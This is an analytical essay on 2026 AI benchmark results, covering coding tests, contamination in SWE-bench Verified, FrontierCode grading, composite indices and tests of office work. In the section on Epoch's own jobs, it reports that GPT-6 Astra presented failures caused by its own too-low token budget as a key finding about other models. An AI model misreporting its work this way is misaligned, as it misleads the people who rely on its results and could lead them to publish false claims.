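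Google and OpenAI published DeepSWE results a day apart that rank Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in opposite orders. Google's table, as reproduced in Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, lists Opus 5 at 74.0% and Gemini at 73.7%. OpenAI's table lists Gemini at 73.8% and Opus 5 at 73.7%.

Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench also depends on the source. It is 2.1 points in OpenAI's table but 0.3 points on the public leaderboard, which Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reproduces and where Astra has 58.2% and Fable 5.1 has 57.9%. These scores are consistent with five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, with 192 successes for Astra and 191 for Fable 5.1. The leaderboard's margins of error, 2.8 and 3.8 points, cover only the variation between runs. With only 66 tasks, the choice of tasks adds several more points of uncertainty.

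By October both models had dropped down the leaderboard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 64.8%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 61.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol tied with Astra at 58.2%, and its run cost about $600, compared with $3,300 for Astra's.

### Why Gemini 3.8 Flash fell so far

Gemini finished almost 39 points behind Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a gap too large to be due to chance. On the older version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, it came first by Google's figures, with 89.4% against 89.1% for Opus 5 and 88.8% for Sol.

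Other models fell as well. This table sets the DeepSWE scores that Google published beside the scores on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard:

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Harness on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 53.9% | Claude Code |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | 19.1% | mini-SWE-agent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 37.3% | Codex |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.6% | 21.5% | Codex |
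| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.3% | 11.2% | mini-SWE-agent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.8% | 12.4% | Claude Code |

GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, scored 48 points lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than on DeepSWE, even though it ran in OpenAI's own harness. Gemini scored 55 points lower. The main cause is therefore most likely that Terminal-Bench 4.0 is harder and more varied, and separates models that score similarly on the other tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1 was close to saturation, with three models within 0.6 points of each other near 89%. This is an inference from the scores, but it accounts for the results of Terra and Sol as well as Gemini.

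The harness may have lowered Gemini's score. The two Gemini models are the only ones on the leaderboard that ran in mini-SWE-agent, while the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, for example, ran in Claude Code. On DeepSWE, all the models run in mini-SWE-agent, so its shortcomings should affect them all. The size of any effect on Gemini's score is unknown because the leaderboard has no run of the model in another harness, but it could be large. On ARC-AGI-3, two memory settings in the harness raised Astra's score by more than 30 points.

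Gemini also used 17.2 billion tokens on its run, over 11 times as many as Astra. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says the model "works harder", with extra reasoning and repeated tool calls, and may use more tokens as a result. Most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 are refusals or cases where a model exceeded its output token limit. Claude Sonnet 5, which used 21.6 billion tokens, sometimes hit that limit, and Gemini may have done so too. But heavy token use can't be the whole explanation, since Sonnet 5.5 used 19.4 billion and came second.

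Because of the extra tokens, Gemini cost about two-thirds more than Astra for each task it solved on this benchmark, even though Google charges less than a tenth of what OpenAI charges per token for Astra. Google's claim that the model beats most larger ones on DeepSWE "at a fraction of the cost" may be true, but it could mislead someone with harder tasks.

Faulty tasks are a less likely cause of the reversal. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order. The rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order.

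Gemini's last place in the Coding Agent Index probably has another cause, because that index used the older Terminal-Bench, where Gemini did well. If Artificial Analysis measured roughly the same scores as Google on the index's other two components, Gemini would have scored about 20% on SWE-Atlas-QnA and Opus 5 about 41%. That would mean Gemini was much worse at explaining existing code than at changing it.

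### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Datacurve wrote new tasks and Cognition keeps its tasks private to guard against contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's tasks or solutions are in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed to this risk because its tasks and solutions come from popular open-source projects. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026 because an audit found both contamination and tests that rejected correct solutions.

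At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks in the audit. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. A model that wrote a working function under another name would fail.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One task came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate problems. The description mentioned only one, but the tests checked all three, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed.

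Contamination makes such faults worse, since a model that has memorized the original solution can supply the missing details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Passing a task like this is better evidence of memory than of programming skill.

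OpenAI looked for contamination in other companies' models by giving GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to get another model to reveal them. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected line of code and the line numbers when given only a task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI published examples like these but no rate for each model, so the audit can't show which model's scores memorization had raised most. This matters because Huang found that most of the top ten systems in the ranking were already too close to separate.

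OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place. It found some contamination there too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete solution. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped its version of SWE-bench Pro from the Coding Agent Index and added DeepSWE.

METR found in March 2026 that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Better tests would not have solved this problem. The patches came from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The agents had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments as a human contributor would, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

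### FrontierCode's maintainer standard

FrontierCode judges a model's code by whether a project's maintainer would merge it, rather than by whether it passes the tests. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues report that more than 20 open-source developers built the first version from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. The model also gets the project's guidelines on testing and style, and must work out the rest from the code.

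The grading has several parts:

- Hidden tests check whether the change works. If a valid solution uses different names from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to it.
- The grader runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they must fail. A test that passes on the broken program hasn't captured the problem.
- Automatic checks limit which files the model may touch and how much it may change.
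- A language model reviews the quality of the code against the maintainer's written criteria.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker, which would stop a merge, or as a non-blocker, such as a point of style.

Version 2.0 followed on October 27, 2026. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Cognition put particular weight on thoroughness. If a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the model should find and fix both. These are the launch results, each at the model's best effort setting:

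| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

In the new version, the gap between first and last place grew from 10.7 points to 27.8, and SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth. The standard error of a difference between two models on the benchmark's 132 tasks is around 4 points, so Opus 5.5's 2.7-point lead over Astra could be due to chance, but Astra's 14-point lead over Grok 4.7 is very unlikely to be.

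In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in the company's comparison. It was 3.6 points above Opus 5.5, a difference that could again be due to chance. These percentages are not shares of tasks solved, because a solution that clears every blocker earns between 70% and 100%, depending on the non-blockers. A small lead might therefore come entirely from points of style. Fable 5.2 could have cleared the blockers in anywhere from 49% to 70% of its attempts.

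Other coding tests from the same autumn had different leaders. On Agentic Coding 2.0, another benchmark that Snorkel AI lists, Astra came first with 47.6%. Muse Wonder came second with 43.6%, although it scored little more than half as much as Astra on FrontierCode 2.0.

### Whether a maintainer's standard is a matter of taste

FrontierCode is built on maintainers' judgment, so it may rank models by how well they happen to match maintainers' personal preferences. In one task from the first version, the model had to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning that a program prints. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the others directly to the error output. A user would see the same text that the maintainer's preferred version prints, but Opus 4.8 failed because the maintainer had made the preferred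 form a blocker.

Lu and colleagues have a good answer in this case. The model's version works only as long as the function and the error output send text to the same place. If a programmer later redirected the warnings to a file, only the first line of each would go there. A maintainer therefore has a practical reason to reject the code, even though no test of its present behavior would reveal a fault.

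Cognition concedes that rubrics are subjective and describes how it tried to control for this. The person who writes a task must explain each criterion, try to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, and then write a valid solution that differs from the reference. If the valid solution fails, the rubric is too strict. The task writer also writes four solutions of varying quality to check that their scores come out in the right order. An experienced reviewer and a Cognition researcher then review the result. By Cognition's measurements, FrontierCode accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro does.

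These steps should remove careless criteria and make the grading hard to exploit. They are weaker evidence that a second maintainer would have set the same standard, and Lu and colleagues report no rate of agreement between maintainers of the same project. METR had to adjust for noise, which suggests that such decisions do vary. Because the benchmark covers dozens of projects, differences between individual maintainers should partly cancel out, but preferences that most maintainers share will not.

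A user can also state such preferences in a few lines of instructions. When OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode 1.1, it added a message telling the model to reuse existing utilities, follow the project's conventions and avoid unrelated cleanup, and giving the goal as "clean, mergeable code". FrontierCode grades all of these things. OpenAI says it didn't optimize the message for the benchmark. Its Codex product includes a similar message, so the score is a fair guide to that product but a less certain guide to how Astra codes without such instructions. Even with the message, Astra came third on the Main set and second on the Extended set.

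## Two composite indices and the weights behind them

A composite index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Like single benchmarks, composite indices can disagree about which model is better, and in September 2026 two widely cited ones ranked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in opposite order. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra came first on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with 166 points, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. OpenAI's own launch table shows Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, by 65.7 to 61.2.

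Epoch AI uses models' scores to estimate how informative each benchmark is, whereas Artificial Analysis chooses a small set of tests and fixes the weight of each.

### How Epoch calculates the ECI

The ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Not every model has taken the same ones, so a plain average would reward a model for having taken easier tests. Epoch therefore estimates how hard each benchmark is. If one model has taken benchmarks A and B, and another has taken B and C, their scores on B show how the two models compare. Epoch can then compare the difficulty of A and C. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* likens this to chess, where players and puzzles can be rated on the same scale.

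Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the relation that Epoch fits to the scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point. Epoch's example uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

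| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its ARC-AGI score from 20% to 80%, and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of ability.

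The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2 points. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 165, halfway between the two models, the formula predicts that Astra would score about 55% and Fable 5.1 about 45% if the benchmark had ARC-AGI's slope, or 52% and 48% if it had WeirdML's. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 2 points is about seven weeks of progress at that rate.

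Epoch reports a 90% interval around each score. For the top models of mid-2026, these intervals were about 6 points wide. Opus 5, for example, scored 161.6, with an interval from 158.9 to 164.7. But two models with overlapping intervals can still be easy to rank, because their scores share part of the uncertainty. For instance, if Epoch has underestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, both scores are too low.

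Since November, Epoch has also published direct comparisons, which avoid this problem. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 and a 72% probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

### Epoch's scores for mathematics and software

Epoch also calculates ECI scores for single fields. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its results in that field alone. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a mathematics score of 170 means the model did as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170. Astra scored 170 in mathematics in September, which Lee describes as a record. In software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

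Restricting the index to software turns Astra's 2-point lead into a 3-point deficit. This conflicts with OpenAI's launch table, where Astra beat Fable 5.1 in all five coding rows that include both models. Epoch publishes a score for a field with as few as two benchmarks, so a different choice of software tests could easily change the order. The field scores also can't show whether models are improving faster in mathematics than in software, because Epoch's method makes both rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

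The 99% probability assumes that one number can describe each model, and it depends on Epoch's mix of benchmarks. It doesn't mean that Astra has a 99% chance of doing better than Fable 5.1 on a particular programming job.

### What the Artificial Analysis index contains

Artificial Analysis runs the tests in its index itself and takes a weighted average of the results. OpenAI's table used version 4.1.1, a minor update of the version that Artificial Analysis introduced in June 2026. In September Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3, and by late November the Artificial Analysis methodology page described version 5.0.1. Tests and weights changed each time:

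| Test | What a model does | v4.1 | v4.3 | v5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | produces work from 44 occupations | 20% | 10% | – |
| AA-Briefcase | does tasks from multi-week office projects | – | 15% | 15% |
| τ³-Bench Banking | handles banking customer service | 14% | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | does office work in business applications | – | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | answers questions on long professional documents | – | 10% | 5% |
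| Terminal-Bench | does technical work on the command line | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| SciCode | writes scientific programs | 8% | 10% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes code to a maintainer's standard | – | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | does scientific work on the command line | – | – | 15% |
| CritPt | solves research-level physics problems | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | answers graduate-level science questions | 6% | – | – |
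| Humanity's Last Exam | answers expert questions from many fields | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | recalls facts and avoids wrong guesses | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| AA-LCR | reasons over long texts | 6% | 5% | – |

None of the three versions has a test devoted to mathematics, Astra's strongest field on the ECI. GDPval-AA had the largest weight in version 4.1, and Astra did worse on it than its predecessor, Sol. These differences in content probably explain much of the disagreement between the two indices in September.

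### How weights can change the leader

Three rows from OpenAI's launch table show how much can depend on the weights:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 55.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 57.2 | 65.0 |
| AutomationBench | 41.4 | 31.4 |
| Average with equal weights | 52.2 | 50.7 |
| Average with half the weight on the exam | 53.4 | 54.3 |

Astra leads when the three tests have equal weights, but Fable 5.1 leads in the last row, where the exam counts for half and the other two tests for a quarter each. If the exam has weight w and the other two tests share the rest equally, Astra's overall lead is 6.05(1 − w) − 7.8w, because it leads by 2.1 and 10.0 points on those two tests, or 6.05 on average, and trails by 7.8 on the exam. The lead is zero when w is about 0.44. Someone who cares mostly about expert knowledge could reasonably give the exam more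 weight than that, and someone who wants an office assistant much less.

Even with equal weights, the result depends on the scale of each test. Astra, Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5 are the four models in OpenAI's table with scores on all three tests. If one rescales each test so that the lowest of the four scores becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100, the equal-weight average is 81 for Fable 5.1 and 67 for Astra. The order reverses because the four models are only 7.8 points apart on the exam, and rescaling stretches that gap to 100 points.

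For the same reason, the weights Artificial Analysis publishes don't fully describe a test's influence. GPQA Diamond had a weight of 6% in version 4.1 of the index, but the six models in OpenAI's table score within 3.4 points of each other on the test, so it could separate two of them by at most 0.2 points on the index. Terminal-Bench had a weight of 16%, but several top models scored about 89% on the old version of the test, so it did little to separate them. Its weight fell to 10% in version 4.2 of the index, but its influence probably grew when version 4.3 adopted the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for Astra and 39.9% for Sol on that test, a difference of 1.9 points on the index.

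For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis also has to decide how to convert the score to the index's scale. Graders check each piece of work against a list of requirements and compare pairs of submissions, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into an Elo rating, as used in chess. To include this rating in the index, it subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore becomes 5 percentage points, or 0.75 points on the index at a weight of 15%. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect without changing the official weight.

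The ECI also has weights, but Epoch doesn't set them by hand. Its formulas imply that the weight of one score in a model's ECI is roughly proportional to α²μ(1 − μ)/σ², where μ is the expected score and σ measures how noisy the benchmark is. Steep, reliable benchmarks get the most weight, and each benchmark counts most for models that score about 50% on it. At 98%, μ(1 − μ) is about a thirteenth of its value at 50%, so a benchmark loses most of its influence as it becomes saturated. This is an advantage over fixed weights, which Artificial Analysis has to keep revising by hand. But the ECI's weights differ from model to model, so readers can't look them up in a single table.

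### New versions and new scores

The version in OpenAI's table was outdated a day after the launch. On September 4, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2, which dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. It also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the index. Fable 5.1 still led, with Astra second. Version 4.3 added Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA, a version of Zapier's test that gives partial credit. On September 9, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put both models at 53, with Astra costing about 40% as much per task as Fable.

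| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |

Fable 5.1's 4.5-point lead over Astra disappeared, and Astra's lead over Sol grew from 0.3 points to about 6. Two components account for about 4 of those 6 points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 contributes 1.9 points. The part of AA-Omniscience that measures wrong guesses contributes another 2, because it has a weight of 5% and Astra's hallucination rate was 51% while Sol's was 92%.

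Artificial Analysis had been preparing a larger revision for months and had held back changes to keep the index stable through major launches. Saturation and the risk of gaming are good reasons to replace tests, whichever company gains. But in the first ten days of September, the index showed either a clear win for Fable 5.1 or a tie, depending on the day.

Smaller updates can also move scores by more than the gaps between leading models. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that grade three of its tests and adopted a corrected version of the banking test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

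Because of these revisions, scores from different versions aren't comparable. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 came out. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index in November with 65. This doesn't show that Fable 5.2 was slightly worse than Fable 5.1, which has 65.7 in OpenAI's table, because between June and late November Artificial Analysis removed tests that had carried 54% of the weight in version 4.1 and updated all the others.

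### Why Astra's ECI rose from 166 to 169

Epoch fixes two points on its scale, at 130 and 150, which makes scores easier to compare over time. Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra at about the same level. Bogaart and colleagues give the previous record as 169, for GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 166 in September.

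Epoch recalculates the index as new benchmark results arrive, and in early November it also changed the statistical method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average, and Bogaart and colleagues say it made no notable difference to any frontier model. Most of Astra's 3-point rise therefore probably came from new benchmark results.

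The new method may still have helped Astra more than most models. The old method minimized the squared difference between predicted and actual scores. Near 100%, even a large increase in capability barely changes the predicted score, so a score of 98% had only about 1/160 of the weight of a score of 50%. In the new method, Epoch assumes that scores near 100% are less noisy, which raises that fraction to about 1/13. Astra has many scores near the maximum, so the change should affect it more than it affects weaker models.

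No finite capability gives an expected score of 100%, so Epoch enters scores of exactly 100% as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model with an expected score of 99.9% is 33 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty. With a limit of 99%, it would be only 22 points above. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but the choice of limit still matters, as Tim H (2026) pointed out two weeks after the change in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

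*A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified model of the ECI to show that a near-perfect score gives only a rough estimate of a model's ability. An AI model that scores 50% on the private part of FrontierMath Tier 4 would have an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and one that scores 95% would have an ECI of 176 ± 4. The 4-point margin is as large as most of the gaps between top models in this case.

### Whether a composite is worth having

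The best argument for an index is that it reduces noise. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 alone, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 6 points, even with the results paired by task. The same rough calculation for every test in version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, combined using the index's weights, gives a standard error of a little under 2 points. A 4-point lead on the index is therefore unlikely to be chance, while a lead of 1 or 2 points easily could be. There is also direct evidence that pooling benchmarks improves rankings.

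An index also covers more kinds of work than any single test. OpenAI chose which tests to show in its opening charts for Astra, but a developer can't choose which components of an index to show. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model, including those where a model does badly.

Missing scores are a bigger problem for the ECI. Epoch includes a model if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so two models can have ECIs based on quite different sets of tests. The method corrects for differences in difficulty between the sets, but not for a set that happens to suit a model's strengths, as might occur if a developer published only its best results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

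A more basic objection is that capability has no natural scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where modeling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. If so, a rise from 169 to 174 may not reflect the same gain in capability as a rise from 150 to 155, even though both are five points. This matters more for claims about the speed of progress than for rankings, since stretching part of the scale wouldn't change the order of the models.

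Rankings depend more on the assumption that a single number is enough to describe a model's ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four scores instead, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-and-answer tests. AI models have passed every group of humans in the comparison on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. A single number also hides differences between Epoch's own field scores. In September, Astra's scores in mathematics and software were 6 points apart, three times its overall lead over Fable 5.1.

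## Office and freelance work judged by human standards

Epoch AI's composite index gives GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but the two models tied for the lead on the Epoch Automation Reports, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes this test, which is built from jobs that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects.

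A list of requirements like this is a rubric, and the score is the share of its items that a model's output meets. In some other tests of office and freelance work, a judge picks the better of two pieces of work. In others, people decide whether a paying client would accept the work. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the larger Claude Fable 5.2 when a judge compared pairs, but Fable 5.2 did better when work was scored by rubric or by whether a client would accept it.

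### Epoch's test of its own jobs

Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would receive, and one attempt at each task with no human help. Epoch, which would have used the work itself, wrote the tasks and evaluated the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

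Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier version with a simpler rule. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand some of his own tasks to AI, and counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the result in practice. The AI failed every task. A rule that strict gives every model a score of zero, so it can't rank them. A rubric can rank models that all fail because it gives credit for the parts of a job that each model does well.

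The leading models all failed the October test. Hong and colleagues say that if a human had handed in their work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision every time. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to AI. The 65% score may overstate how close the models are to that point, because they may have met the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

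Astra's worst reported mistake was in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on how much text the models could produce (the token budget), so 22% of the runs gave no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own setup had caused them.

Fable 5.1 reportedly made a different kind of mistake when Epoch asked it for a graphic and supplied many examples of Epoch's house style. The model produced a cluttered graph, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. In general, the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgment or infer a pattern from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

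Hong reported new results in November for Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and again none met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 scores 8 points higher on Epoch's composite index than Fable 5.1 did in October, a gain that would take about seven months at the recent rate. Its work still wasn't good enough for Epoch to use unrevised.

### Whether a tie at 65% means equal usefulness

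Two AI drafts can get the same score even though only one of them saves time. Suppose a job takes an employee 10 hours, and checking an AI's draft of it takes 1 hour. One draft meets 65% of the requirements and has small faults throughout, which take 2 hours to fix, so the employee saves 7 hours. Another draft also meets 65%, but it rests on a faulty experiment, so the employee has to start again. The job then takes 11 hours, one more than without the AI.

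The two mistakes that Hong and colleagues describe differ in how easy they are to spot. Anyone who looks at Fable 5.1's cluttered graph can see that something is wrong, but Astra's false finding looked like a result, and a reader would have had to examine the failed runs to discover the cause. If the employee misses such an error, the harm goes beyond lost hours, because Epoch might publish a false claim. One example from each model is far too little to conclude that Astra's mistakes are generally harder to spot than Fable 5.1's, but a rubric that counts items can't show whether they are.

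Astra would be the better buy at an equal score if it cost about 40% as much per task as Fable 5.1 on Epoch's work, as it did on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Price per token is a poor guide to cost per task. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 at high effort and Opus 5.5 at maximum effort had nearly identical scores on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token, but it averaged $12.82 per task against $6.72 for Fable 5.2.

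The tie is also uncertain, because with 11 tasks and one attempt at each, luck has a large effect on the scores. If the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be about 6 points. The 95% interval would then extend about 13 points to either side of zero, so either model could be well ahead on work of this kind.

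The tie at 65% shows that neither model had an obvious advantage at Epoch, even though Astra led the composite index by 3 points in October. But the two models may still not be equally useful.

### What 11 tasks from one employer can show

A small test can show that models fall short more reliably than it can rank them. None of the leading models' outputs was good enough, and that result doesn't depend on a difference of a few rubric items. But 11 failures out of 11 still leave some doubt, because a model that could do 24% of such tasks acceptably would fail all 11 about one time in 20.

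Epoch also removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to keep a benchmark difficult, but it partly explains why none of the work in the test was acceptable. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, the average score could stay near 65% for years while AI takes over more of the institute's work. The list of removed tasks may then be a better measure of automation than the score.

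The bigger limitation is that Epoch is a single, unusual employer. It studies AI, and few other offices need someone to design experiments on language models or investigate data centers. Some of its requirements reflect house style, and another organization might have accepted Fable 5.1's crowded graph. The test also gave the models no chance to respond to comments, although a manager would normally give a new employee several. But Epoch knows exactly what it needs from each job, while an outside grader would have to guess. Its results are good evidence about work at Epoch, reasonable evidence about similar research work elsewhere, and weak evidence about accounting or sales.

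### Choosing between two pieces of work

An expert who compares two reports can consider everything that makes one better, including how easy it is to read, while a grader with a rubric can only give credit for what the rubric lists.

In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts in each field compare a model's work with a human professional's. OpenAI chose industries by their contribution to US gross domestic product. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) consider this a mistake in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, and built their own benchmark, GDPx, around the fields where they expect frontier models to matter most. Artificial Analysis adapted OpenAI's tasks for GDPval-AA, in which a language model compares the work of two AI models. The wins and losses determine each model's Elo rating.

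AA-Briefcase, the firm's test of longer office projects, scores models both against written requirements and in head-to-head comparisons. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.2 in the comparisons, by 1,800 Elo points to 1,785, but that Fable 5.2 meets the requirements more often. The models and tasks are the same, so the leader changes because of the scoring rule.

Opus 5.5's 15-point lead on AA-Briefcase is tiny. In the standard Elo formula, a model that is d points ahead should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its comparisons, which is about 52% for a 15-point lead. Telling a 52% win rate from a coin toss would take about 2,000 independent comparisons between the two models. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports 95% intervals of about 25 points either way on another Elo ranking, based on 55 tasks in building 3D scenes. If the AA-Briefcase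 ratings are about as precise, chance could easily explain Opus 5.5's lead.

Chance is a less convincing explanation when Opus 5.5 leads on both tests. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, notes that Opus 5.5 is also ahead on GDPval-AA. He points out that both tests rely on a judge to evaluate the finished work, so the grading isn't fully objective. The judge may simply like Opus 5.5's style. But style can be part of a report's quality, and Mowshowitz himself prefers Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 for editing because he finds it better at that task.

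### Whether a client would accept the work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) has a stricter rule. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about $600 each. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

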